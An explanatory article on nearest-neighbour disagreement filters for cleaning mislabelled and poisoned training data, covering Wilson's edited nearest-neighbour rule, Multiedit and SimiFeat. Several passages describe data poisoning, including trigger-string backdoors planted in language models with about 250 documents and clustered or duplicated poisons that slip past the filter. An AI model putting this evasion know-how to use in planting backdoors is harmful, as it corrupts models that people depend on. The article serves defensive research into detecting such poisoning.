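# Nearest-neighbour disagreement as a filter for poisoned and mislabelled training data

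## What is a nearest-neighbour disagreement filter, and what is it meant to remove?

A nearest-neighbour disagreement filter cleans the data used to train a machine-learning model. It compares each training example with the examples most similar to it, and removes the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. Similar examples usually belong to the same class, so a label that differs from those of similar examples is more likely than most to be wrong. Wilson published the first version in 1972 as an editing rule. Known as edited nearest neighbour (ENN), it is still part of ordinary statistical software. The R function documented in RDocumentation's *enn* applies it with three neighbours by default. In 2019 researchers applied the same rule to the internal features of neural networks, as a defence against people who tamper with training data, and called it Deep k-NN.

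### Embeddings and neighbours

A labelled training example consists of some content, such as a photograph, and a label that names its class, such as "cat". A classifier learns from many of these pairs to label new content. Checking an example against similar ones requires a way to measure similarity. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because two photographs of the same cat in different light can differ at nearly every pixel. Practitioners therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model, called the encoder, assigns to an example so that similar examples lie close together. *Embeddings* (Boyd and Syed, 2025) gives a typical length of anywhere from two or three numbers, for drawing pictures, to a thousand or more, for AI work.

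Google's *Embeddings*, a tutorial for beginners, builds a food embedding by hand. One number records how much a dish resembles a sandwich, and another how much it resembles a dessert. Hot dog and shawarma are close together, and apple strudel is far from both. In a real embedding, the encoder learns the numbers from data, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name.

The distance between two embeddings is usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The common alternative is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way. If every embedding has length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank neighbours identically. The k nearest neighbours of an example are the k other examples with the smallest distances to it.

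Which examples an encoder places close together depends on how it was trained. In Google's example, a model that predicts the time of day for a dish would place cereal and breakfast sausage close together, while one that separates vegetarian food from the rest would place them far apart. In an older word embedding, Boyd and Syed list "dog" as the nearest neighbour of "cat", ahead of "pet". That is reasonable for words, but an image encoder that placed cats nearest to dogs would be useless for catching cats mislabelled as dogs. Current encoders can handle more than words, and *Gemini Embedding 2* (Loher, Twu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that places text, images, audio and video in a single space.

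### The rule in three steps

1. **Embed.** Run every training example through the encoder.
2. **Find neighbours.** For each example, find the k others whose embeddings lie closest.
3. **Compare labels.** Take the most common label among those k neighbours, and remove the example if its own label is different.

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses Euclidean distance and keeps an example when its label is the most common, or tied for most common, among its nearest neighbours. The filter always looks for neighbours in the original data set, so removing one example does not affect whether another is kept. It does not need a separate set of known clean examples.

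Some versions replace the yes-or-no decision with a score. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) defines a "local disagreement ratio", the share of an example's neighbours that have a different label. It sets k, the number of neighbours compared, to the square root of the size of the example's class, so k is 100 for a class of 10,000 examples and 10 for a class of 100.

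### A worked example

Suppose an encoder gives each of eleven pet photographs a number between 0 and 100, with typical cats at the low end and typical dogs at the high end. Only photographs B, G and H are mislabelled. The filter gives these results with k = 3.

| Photo | Position | Shows | Label | Labels of the 3 nearest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | cat | cat | dog, cat, cat | kept |
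| B | 14 | cat | **dog** | cat, cat, cat | removed |
| C | 21 | cat | cat | dog, cat, cat | kept |
| D | 40 | cat | cat | dog, cat, cat | kept |
| E | 46 | dog | dog | cat, cat, cat | removed |
| F | 50 | cat | cat | dog, cat, cat | kept |
| G | 60 | dog | **cat** | cat, cat, dog | kept |
| H | 62 | dog | **cat** | cat, cat, dog | kept |
| I | 80 | dog | dog | dog, dog, cat | kept |
| J | 85 | dog | dog | dog, dog, cat | kept |
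| K | 92 | dog | dog | dog, dog, cat | kept |

The rule is meant to remove points like B, a cat labelled "dog" in the middle of the cats. It also removes E, a correctly labelled dog, because E looks rather like a cat and its two closest neighbours, F and D, are cats.

G and H are dogs labelled "cat", and the filter keeps both. Each is the other's closest neighbour, which gives the wrong label one vote, and F, a real cat just across the border, supplies the second. If either label were corrected, the filter would remove the other photograph. Deeper among the dogs, the pair would have lost the vote two to one, but three mislabelled photographs close together would pass even there, because each would get two votes from the others. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in a deliberate attack. The planted examples sit so close together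 that their nearest neighbours tend to share their label, and only neighbours further out carry the opposite one.

Increasing k to 7 lets the filter catch B, G and H, but it also removes E, I, J and K, the correctly labelled dogs. There are too few of them to win a vote among seven neighbours, so the cleaned data set contains only cats.

### Honest mistakes and planted ones

Many bad labels are simply mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets. Closer inspection can find far more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. One photograph of a suspension bridge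 was labelled "pier". Another showed a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, and non-experts can barely tell the two snakes apart.

A disagreement filter has a fair chance of catching the bridge if the encoder places it among other bridges. It is less likely to catch the snake, since the two species probably share a neighbourhood. A third of the images show objects from several classes, so an image's label can be correct and still differ from those of its nearest neighbours.

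A poison is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. The simplest kind is a label flip, in which the attacker gives an example the wrong label. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let a certain advertisement through might submit copies of it marked "not spam".

A clean-label poison is a training example with altered content and a label that still looks correct. It suits attackers who cannot control the labelling. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the case of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels. In an example from Peri and colleagues, the attacker wants the model to classify one particular airplane photograph as a frog. They take photographs of frogs and change the pixels so slightly that a person still sees a frog,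 but the network's internal features for those frogs move until they surround the features of the airplane. Training then shifts the boundary between the classes to keep the altered frogs on the frog side, which puts the airplane on that side too.

People are poor at spotting such changes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered content but not labels. But the attack puts examples labelled "frog" among airplanes, which a label vote can detect.

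A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with a few documents in which gibberish followed a trigger string. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. As few as 250 such documents were enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. These documents have no class labels, so step three of the rule has nothing to compare. In image classifiers, the trigger is often a small patch, which an attacker can combine with either a flipped label or a correct one. "Backdoor" therefore describes the model's behaviour, while "label flip" and "clean-label" describe how the attacker made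 the poison.

### Measuring success

Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed examples that were bad. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, write both as ratios of counts:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{bad examples removed}}{\text{all bad examples}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{bad examples removed}}{\text{all examples removed}}.$$

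On the pet photographs, the filter has a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1/2 with k = 3. Moving to k = 7 raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to 3/7. Computing recall or precision requires knowing which examples are bad, so many experiments corrupt a data set on purpose.

Against an attacker, the attack success rate is what ultimately matters. It is the share of trials, or of triggered inputs, in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For a second backdoor, Souly and colleagues counted how often a model switched from English to German after the trigger.

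Recall alone does not determine the attack success rate. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack with a recall of only 60%. If the attacker had planted 1,000, a recall of 75% would have left 250 in place, which is enough for the attack to work. A filter can also reduce the attack success rate to zero by discarding the whole data set. Han and colleagues therefore ask that a filter stop the attack, leave the model about as accurate as one trained on the original clean data, and discard few examples.

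### Label votes and density scores

Density-based outlier scores also start from embeddings and neighbours, and it is easy to confuse them with the disagreement filter. They flag an example because its neighbours are unusually far away, without using labels. The simplest such score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, also use a relative version, the simplified local outlier factor:

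$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here q is the example under test, NN<sub>k</sub>(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and k-dist is the distance from an example to its own k-th neighbour. A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a score well above 1 means that q is isolated. Huang and colleagues applied such scores to CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs, which have no class labels to use in a vote. Backdoored pairs had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones.

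Among the pet photographs, a density score flags the wrong ones. The distance to the third-nearest neighbour is largest for A and K, at 30 each, and both are correctly labelled. The mislabelled G and H score 14 and 16, lower than most. Distance alone cannot identify a wrong label on an ordinary photograph, because changing the label does not change the photograph's position.

The same split appears in a large Google Play data set, with a different anomaly score in place of unlabelled distance. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, studied 870,514 apps, each labelled "removed" if it vanished from the store between two observations, whatever the reason, and "stable" if it did not. A neighbour vote with k = 5 flagged 232,125 of them. Isolation Forest, which isolates points by randomly dividing the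 data instead of measuring distances, flagged 43,527 that were unusual among apps with the same label. The researchers then trained a model on each flagged group alone and tested it on the ordinary mix of apps, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on the apps flagged by the vote gave 0.36, so their labels ran opposite to the usual pattern. Training on the apps flagged as anomalies gave 0.60, which is slightly better than chance. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a vote selects examples whose labels contradict those of their neighbours, whether or not the labels are wrong. The test is therefore good evidence that the two methods select different kinds of examples, but much weaker evidence that the flagged labels are errors.

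### What the rule assumes

The disagreement filter works only if neighbours share a true label. Zhu and colleagues call this condition label clusterability. They allow for exceptions by requiring that an example and its k nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class with probability at least 1 − δ<sub>k</sub>, where a good encoder keeps δ<sub>k</sub> small. Photograph E is one of these exceptions. Raising k can only make the condition harder to meet, since more neighbours have to match.

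The second assumption is that bad examples are outnumbered locally. Wrong labels may make up only 1% of a corpus and still be the majority in one small region. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k, the number of neighbours that vote, to more than twice the number of poisons, so that poisons clustered around one target cannot form a majority in any vote. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so has to base k on a high estimate.

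Finally, the neighbour search has to be feasible at the size of the corpus. Comparing every pair takes about 50 million distance calculations for 10,000 examples and about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> for a billion. Very large collections therefore need approximate search, which is much faster but can miss some of the true nearest neighbours.

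## What did the classical editing rule do, and what was proved about it?

Wilson designed his rule to make a classifier more accurate, not to find labelling mistakes. He worked at the electronics company GTE Sylvania and was thinking of tasks such as reading handwritten characters and decoding hand-keyed Morse, where a person supplies some labelled examples and the designer knows nothing else about the data. The simplest classifier for such a task is the single-nearest-neighbour rule, or 1-NN, which gives a new example the label of the closest stored one. Its weakness is that a single stray label can decide the answer.

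### Wilson's procedure

In *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, Wilson (1972) proposed editing the stored examples with a disagreement filter before using them for classification. The K nearest neighbours of each example vote on its label, with ties broken at random, and all examples whose labels disagree with the vote are removed simultaneously. Each new example then takes the label of the single nearest remaining example.

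In the pet photograph example from the previous section, a new photograph of a cat at position 15 is nearest to B, the cat labelled "dog" at position 14, so plain 1-NN labels the new photograph "dog". Editing with K = 3 deletes B. The new photograph's nearest remaining neighbour is then A, at position 10, so 1-NN labels it "cat".

Every label in Wilson's mathematical model is correct, because the model draws a class at random and then draws an example from that class. The classes overlap, though. In a region where most examples are cats, 1-NN copies the label of an occasional dog onto new examples that are mostly cats, so editing deletes the dog example to prevent these errors.

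Random labelling mistakes fit the same model. If a region contains only cats and a fifth of them are labelled "dog" by accident, the calculation is the same as for a region where a fifth of the animals really are dogs, so the rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The formula

Let p be the probability that an example at a given point belongs to class 1, and q the probability that a majority of its K neighbours do. When the data set is very large, the neighbours lie so close that each of them also belongs to class 1 with probability p. For K = 3, class 1 wins the vote if all three neighbours belong to it or exactly two do:

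$$q=p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

A class 1 example survives with probability q and a class 2 example with probability 1 − q. Wilson concluded that the nearest survivor belongs to class 1 with probability

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If p = 0.8, then q = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Of 1,000 stored examples near the point, 800 belong to class 1 and about 717 of those survive. Of the 200 in class 2, about 21 survive. The nearest survivor therefore belongs to class 1 with probability 717/738, or about 0.972.

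The classifier makes an error when the new example and its nearest survivor belong to different classes, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2 × 0.972, or about 0.217. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve here, called the Bayes error, is 0.20. A classifier achieves it by always answering "class 1", which is wrong only for new examples from class 2.

| Classifier | Chance of answering "class 1" at p = 0.8 | Error at p = 0.8 | Worst ratio to the minimum error, over all p |
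|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, no editing | 0.800 | 0.320 | 2 |
| 3-NN vote, no editing | 0.896 | 0.262 | 1.32 |
| Edit with K = 1, then 1-NN | 0.941 | 0.235 | 1.20 |
| Edit with K = 3, then 1-NN | 0.972 | 0.217 | 1.149 |
| Edit with K = 20, then 1-NN | 0.9996 | 0.200 | 1.066 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.200 | 1 |

The last column gives the guarantee. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data 1-NN makes at most twice the minimum error, an excess of 100%. By Wilson's formula, editing with three neighbours cuts the worst-case excess to about 15%, which occurs where the classes are mixed about 65 to 35. Going from three neighbours to twenty removes only about another eight percentage points, so Wilson doubted that using more than three was worth the trouble.

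In one of his examples, two bell-shaped classes had means four standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier makes two or three errors in 100 on this problem, and the edited rule with K = 3 made about 10% more errors than that. He estimated that at an error rate near 1%, it would take about 100,000 test decisions to tell the two rules apart reliably. Based on one-dimensional problems, he also expected about 50 × K stored examples, or 150 for K = 3, to bring performance close to these limits.

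The edit improves accuracy but discards data. At p = 0.8, it deletes 262 of the 1,000 examples, including 83 from the more common class. If the 200 minority labels were all mistakes, the edit would detect them with 90% recall and 68% precision.

Editing also moves the data towards whichever label is locally most common, even when that label is wrong. Suppose people have labelled 60% of the sidewinder photographs in some region "horned viper". Setting p = 0.6 in the formula shows that editing raises the share of wrong labels to about 73%. The theorem still holds in this case, and a classifier tested against labels from the same careless source would score better after the edit.

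### Why the proof was hard

The formula needs the nearest surviving example to be close to the new one, since otherwise p could be quite different at the two places. Without editing, this is easy to prove, because neighbours get closer as the data grows. Editing makes the proof harder because nearby examples share voters, which links their deletions. With K = 1, for example, two examples that are each other's nearest neighbour are either both kept or both deleted. The proof therefore has to rule out the possibility that editing deletes every example in the area around the new one. Wilson remarked that the proof would be very easy if the editing decisions were independent, and he spends most of his long appendix finding some that are.

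Suppose there are N examples. Wilson draws a small ball around the new point and packs about √N smaller balls into it, none overlapping. The smaller balls shrink as N grows, but slowly enough that each can expect to hold more and more examples. With enough data, every one of them almost certainly contains an example whose K neighbours all lie in the same small ball. Votes in separate balls have no voters in common, so their results are independent. If each of these examples survives with probability at least γ, the chance that editing deletes all of them is at most

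$$(1-\gamma)^{\sqrt N},$$

which falls to zero as N grows. Even with γ as low as 0.1, a hundred independent votes leave about 1 chance in 38,000 that nothing survives. Some survivor therefore lies within any chosen distance of the new point, provided N is large enough. A year later Wagner replaced this argument with a simpler one in *Convergence of the edited nearest neighbor* (1973).

That settles where the nearest survivor is, but not its class. The formula gives the share of class 1 among all survivors near a point, and Wilson assumed that the nearest survivor is typical of them, which it may not be. Linked deletions leave gaps, and a survivor on the edge of a gap is the nearest one for more new examples than a survivor closely surrounded by others. If class 2 is more common or less common among survivors beside gaps than among the rest, the formula is wrong.

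Penrod and Wagner re-examined the rule in 1977. In 1980, Devijver and Kittler changed the procedure so that an independent group of examples does the voting. Broder, Bruckstein and Koplowitz (1985), in *On the performance of edited nearest neighbor rules in high dimensions*, proved that the editing decisions become independent as the number of dimensions grows, which brings Wilson's results "very close to exact". His figures are therefore better approximations in many dimensions than in one or two, as long as the data set is large enough for the limits to apply.

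Hattori and Takahashi (2000), in *A new edited k-nearest neighbor rule in the pattern classification problem*, write that later work disproved the "asymptotic optimality" of Wilson's rule, meaning that its error does not reach the minimum even with unlimited data. This is consistent with Wilson's own account. He described the rule only as coming close to the minimum, and his formula gives an error of 0.217 where the minimum is 0.20.

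### Editing more than once

If one edit removes most of the minority labels, a second might remove nearly all the rest. Tomek (1976) tried two extensions of Wilson's edit in *An Experiment with the Edited Nearest-Neighbor Rule*. One repeats the edit until a pass deletes nothing. The other, all-k editing, makes a single pass and deletes any example whose label loses the vote among its i nearest neighbours for any i from 1 to k.

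Tomek calculated how quickly repeated editing should help. Each pass should reduce the ratio of the rarer class to the more common one near a given point to at most its square, so a ratio of 1/4 would fall to 1/16 or less, then to 1/256 or less. With K = 3 and p = 0.8, a second pass would cut the share of minority labels from 2.8% to about 0.007%, making the classifier nearly optimal.

This calculation treats the survivors of the first pass as independent, and Tomek said he could not prove that this was safe. There is good reason to doubt it, because a minority example survives the first pass only if most of its neighbours share its label, so those left for the second pass tend to be close together in small groups. Photographs G and H, the two dogs labelled "cat", are such a group. They survive the first pass with K = 3, and a second pass over the edited photographs deletes nothing.

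Tomek had no proof, so he used simulation. He drew two classes from normal distributions with means 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 5. The classes overlap so heavily that the best possible classifier is wrong about 34.5% of the time. He generated between 50 and 2,000 examples per class, edited and classified with k = 1, 3 and 5, and averaged the errors over 10 to 40 repetitions. On average, all-k editing did best, followed by repeated editing, Wilson's single edit and no editing. But results varied widely between data sets, and errors rose as the data sets grew. Tomek had not expected this rise and did not explain it.

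Aggressive deletion helps when classes overlap heavily, because the best data set for 1-NN contains only the more common class at every point. On other data it can do harm. In the pet photographs, all-k editing with k = 3 deletes all the correctly labelled cats (A, C, D and F) because each one's nearest neighbour is labelled "dog". It also deletes B and E. The only remaining photographs labelled "cat" are G and H, which both show dogs.

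Results on real data are less extreme, but all-k editing is still not clearly better. In *Analysis of new techniques to obtain quality training sets* (2003), Sánchez, Barandela and colleagues ran both methods with k = 3 on five standard data sets and then classified with 1-NN.

| Data set | Training examples | No editing | Wilson's edit | All-k edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 276 | 65.2% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
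| Pima | 615 | 63.9% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Cancer | 546 | 95.6% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Heart | 216 | 58.2% | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| Wine | 144 | 72.3% | 71.8% | 67.7% |
| Average | | 71.0% | 74.7% | 73.8% |

Most of the differences between the two edits are small compared with the variation between test runs. Editing lowered accuracy on Wine, the smallest dataset, and Sánchez and colleagues suspected that Wine had too few examples to edit safely.

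They also tested relabelling, which Koplowitz and Brown proposed in 1981. If enough of an example's neighbours agree on a class, the method gives the example that label; otherwise it discards the example. A procedure that repeats this step and finishes with Wilson's edit had the highest average, 76.6%. Relabelling keeps useful data that deletion would lose, but a wrong vote adds a false label to the data set, which is worse than losing an example.

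Hattori and Takahashi use another stricter rule, which keeps an example only if all k neighbours share its label. By the same arithmetic as before, 0.4% of the kept examples have the minority label, against 2.8% for a majority vote, when p = 0.8 and k = 3. But the unanimous rule keeps only 41% of the data, instead of 74%. They tested it on the Iris data, 150 flowers from three species. At k = 15, the unanimous rule kept 106 flowers and Wilson's majority rule kept 146. At the best settings, two flowers were misclassified with the unanimous rule, three with Wilson's and four with no editing. These counts are too small to rank the methods.

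### Multiedit

Devijver and Kittler's procedure, Multiedit, deals with the dependence directly by keeping the voters separate from the examples they judge. Kuncheva (1995), in *Editing for the k-nearest neighbors rule by a genetic algorithm*, sets out the steps:

1. Divide the data at random into at least three groups.
2. Classify each group by 1-NN, using only the next group as the stored examples. The last group uses the first.
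3. Discard every example that this misclassifies.
4. Pool the remaining examples and start again with a new random division.
5. Stop when a chosen number of rounds in a row have discarded nothing.

Devijver and Kittler proved that, with unlimited data, 1-NN on the surviving examples reaches the minimum error. Multiedit therefore has the guarantee that Tomek wanted for repeated editing. The division into groups also matters in practice, because two mislabelled photographs that keep each other from being removed under Wilson's rule cannot both do so under Multiedit. If they are in the same group, neither votes for the other, and if they are in different groups, at most one of them can.

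The guarantee has little bearing on small data sets, and Kuncheva gives a problematic example. She used age, height, blood pressure and heart rate to predict which of 485 pilots who had trained in a centrifuge would develop heart rhythm disorders. About a quarter did. She trained on 97 pilots at a time and tested on the other 388. Plain 1-NN was right 63.0% of the time and Wilson's rule 72.3%. Multiedit had the highest accuracy of these methods, 74.4%, because it deleted every pilot with a disorder from the training data within three to seven rounds, after which the classifier predicted "no disorder" for everyone.

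Deleting these records may not have been a mistake by the theorem's standard. If these measurements barely separate the two groups, "no disorder" could be the likelier answer for every pilot, and a classifier with minimum error would always predict it. But the deleted records were probably correct, and they were the ones a doctor would most want to keep. So proving that editing reaches the minimum error doesn't show that it finds bad labels.

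### Condensing

Editing is easy to confuse with condensing, because both shrink a data set for use with 1-NN. Hart introduced condensing in 1968 to save storage and computing time by finding a small subset that still classifies all the remaining examples correctly. Most examples deep inside a class can be removed, since a few can stand in for the rest, but those near the border between classes have to stay.

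Condensing therefore tends to keep the examples that editing removes. The mislabelled cat B sits among correctly labelled cats, so any subset without B would classify it as a cat, which contradicts its label. Every valid subset of the pet photographs therefore has to include B. A planted example with a flipped label would be kept for the same reason, and it would have more influence than before, because condensing would remove many of the correct examples around it.

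Marchiori (2008), in *Hit Miss Networks with Applications to Instance Selection*, describes the two aims as preserving a classifier's competence and enhancing it. Some methods combine them, such as Iterative Case Filtering, which repeats Wilson's edit until it deletes nothing more and then removes superfluous examples. Removing those first would leave the mislabelled examples with few correct neighbours to outvote them.

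Marchiori compared these methods on 22 data sets. Wilson's edit deleted 19.5% of the training examples on average and raised the average accuracy of 1-NN only from 80.3% to 80.5%. The effect varied widely between data sets. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.6% on a set of heart patients and fell from 65.0% to 54.8% on Ringnorm, a set with 20 variables. Editing also removes correctly labelled examples near the border between classes, which a classifier sometimes needs.

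### What the theorems assume

Wilson's theorem assumes that the density of each class is continuous almost everywhere, which is a mild condition. Two other conditions matter far more. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and their number must grow without limit while K stays the same.

The limit assumes infinite data, and results on finite data sets can be far from it. One of Marchiori's data sets has two artificial classes in 50 dimensions and a known minimum error of 5%. With infinite data, Wilson's worst-case ratio implies that editing would bring the 1-NN error down to 6% or less. With 550 training examples, editing reduced it only from 20.4% to 17.8%, which suggests that nearest-neighbour methods approach their limits slowly in many dimensions.

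Theory for finite data sets exists but is too weak to help. Kuncheva and Galar, in *Theoretical and Empirical Criteria for the Edited Nearest Neighbour Classifier*, examined a bound on the gap between a selected subset's error on the training data and its true error. In the easiest case they tried, with one dimension, two classes and only two examples kept, the bound is uninformative about a gap of ten percentage points unless the original data set has more than 164,295 examples. They instead recommend measuring the error directly, by classifying each training example with that example left out.

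An attacker breaks the assumption of independence. If honest mistakes affect 1% of labels at random, the formula for q gives a mislabelled example about a 0.03% chance that at least two of its three neighbours are also mislabelled, so Wilson's rule with K = 3 will nearly always delete it. An attacker who submits three identical copies of an example with the same wrong label raises that chance to 100%, because each copy's two nearest neighbours are the other copies, at distance zero. Adding more honest data does not help, because no honest example can be closer.

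## How well does it find honest labelling errors?

Honest mistakes are the easiest case for a disagreement filter, as long as they fall at random. Suppose two classes lie so far apart that every example shares its true class with all its neighbours, and annotators mislabel each example independently with probability e. With an odd k, the filter removes a mislabelled example whenever fewer than half of its neighbours are also mislabelled. Its recall R is therefore a binomial sum:

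$$R=\sum_{j=0}^{(k-1)/2}\binom{k}{j}e^{j}(1-e)^{k-j}.$$

A correctly labelled example loses the vote when more than half of its neighbours are mislabelled, which happens with probability 1 − R. This gives the precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{eR}{eR+(1-e)(1-R)}.$$

With 20% of labels wrong and k = 3, these formulas give the 90% recall and 68% precision already calculated for Wilson's rule. With k = 9 the sum has five terms:

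$$R=0.134+0.302+0.302+0.176+0.066=0.980.$$

Out of 1,000 examples, the filter now removes about 196 of the 200 wrong labels and only about 16 of the 800 right ones, with a recall of 98% and a precision of 93%. If 40% of the labels are wrong, recall with nine neighbours falls to 73% and precision to 65%.

With more classes, the vote can tolerate more errors. Suppose 60% of the labels in a ten-class data set are wrong, but the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. On average, ten neighbours then cast four votes for the true class and fewer than one for each other class.

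### SimiFeat

Zhu and colleagues, whose label clusterability condition appeared in the first section, used this idea to build SimiFeat, a detector that requires no training on the suspect labels. Its embeddings come from an encoder trained on other data, or on the same images without their labels, so a wrong label cannot affect which examples count as neighbours.

One version of SimiFeat is the disagreement filter with k = 10, run 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images. It flags an example that loses the vote in more than half of the runs. The other version ranks examples by how suspicious they look. For each example it records ŷ, the share of the neighbours' votes that each class received, and scores the example's label j by a cosine similarity:

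$$\text{score}(\hat y,j)=\frac{\hat y_j}{\lVert \hat y\rVert}.$$

The denominator in the cosine score corrects for split votes. Suppose the neighbours' vote shares for three classes are (0.6, 0.4, 0) around an example wrongly labelled class 2, and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) around an example correctly labelled class 1. Ranking by vote share alone would remove the correctly labelled example first, since 0.34 is less than 0.4. The cosine scores are 0.55 for the wrong label and 0.59 for the correct one, so ranking by cosine score removes the mislabelled example first.

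### Estimating the error rate from neighbours

The ranking version also needs a rule for how many examples to remove. It uses a method from *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021), which estimates error rates without any trusted labels.

The simplest case has two classes with the same error rate e. If every example shares its true class with its nearest neighbour, their labels differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A data set in which 32% of these pairs disagree therefore has an error rate of 20%. (80% would also fit, but not if most labels are right.)

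When the classes have different error rates, pairs are not enough and the method adds the second-nearest neighbour. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats, and annotators label 30% of the cats "dog" and 10% of the dogs "cat". The label "cat" then appears with these probabilities:

- on one photograph: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40
- on a photograph and its nearest neighbour: 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.25
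- on a photograph and its two nearest neighbours: 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.172

Counting labels gives these three numbers, which determine the three unknowns (the share of cats and the two error rates), again provided that most labels are right. By Bayes' rule, 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% of the photographs labelled "cat" and 0.15/0.60 = 25% of those labelled "dog" are mislabelled. SimiFeat removes that share of each group, starting with the lowest scores.

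The estimate requires only two neighbours of the same true class, which is an easier condition to meet than requiring ten. But it assumes that annotators' mistakes on neighbouring photographs are independent. If similar photographs tend to get the same wrong label, their labels agree more often than the estimate assumes, and the estimate is too low.

### Results against trained detectors

Zhu and colleagues tested SimiFeat on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. One set of labels came from crowd workers, who got about 16% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100 wrong. They also corrupted the original labels in three ways. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other class at random, asymmetric noise changes it to a fixed wrong class for each original class, and instance-dependent noise produces errors that depend on the image.

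SimiFeat was compared with four detectors that train a network on the noisy labels. The best known is confident learning, which judges each example with a model that was not trained on it. For each class, it averages the probability the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. It flags an example as a likely error if the model gives a class other than its label a probability above that class's average. TracIn measures how much training on an example changes the model's loss on that example, and CORES discards examples with a high loss during training. The fourth takes a vote on each example's label among its nearest neighbours in the trained network's output layer.

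The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

| Data and errors | Confident learning | TracIn | CORES | Vote in trained network | SimiFeat, vote | SimiFeat, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human | 55.9 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 80.6 | 76.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 95.6 |
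| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 30% | 76.5 | 73.5 | 7.7 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10, instance 40% | 62.9 | 58.9 | 87.4 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 64.6 | 61.8 | 3.5 | 57.4 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 79.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 30% | 53.0 | 48.4 | 0.0 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-100, instance 40% | 50.1 | 49.9 | 9.7 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 73.5 |

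The binomial model matches one of these results fairly closely. With ten neighbours, 30% asymmetric errors and ties broken at random, it predicts an F1 of about 85%, compared with the 82.5% that SimiFeat's vote scored on CIFAR-10.

Much of SimiFeat's lead comes from its encoder. In a second experiment, every method used the same embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs. On the human CIFAR-10 labels, the gap between SimiFeat's vote and TracIn shrank from 27 points to 6. On the human CIFAR-100 labels, TracIn scored 79.3%, level with SimiFeat's ranking version and above the vote's 76.3%. Confident learning remained well behind on both sets of labels.

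Removing the flagged examples also improved classifiers on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with error-prone labels. Test accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.5% after SimiFeat used CLIP to discard 30% of the training data. It reached 73.6% with a different encoder that was first trained for one pass over the noisy data.

### How encoder quality limits k

A larger k averages out random errors, but it also brings in examples of other classes. Zhu and colleagues write the trade-off as a lower bound:

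$$P(\text{vote correct})\ \ge\ (1-\delta_k)\cdot P(\text{fewer than half of } k+1 \text{ labels are wrong}).$$

Here δ<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a neighbourhood contains more than one true class, and the count of k + 1 includes the example's own label. At an error rate of 40%, increasing k from 5 to 20 raises the second factor from 54% to 83%. If 20% of neighbourhoods are mixed at k = 5, this improves the bound only if fewer than 47% are mixed at k = 20. For most of the encoders they tried, the bound rose and then fell as k increased, and they chose k = 10.

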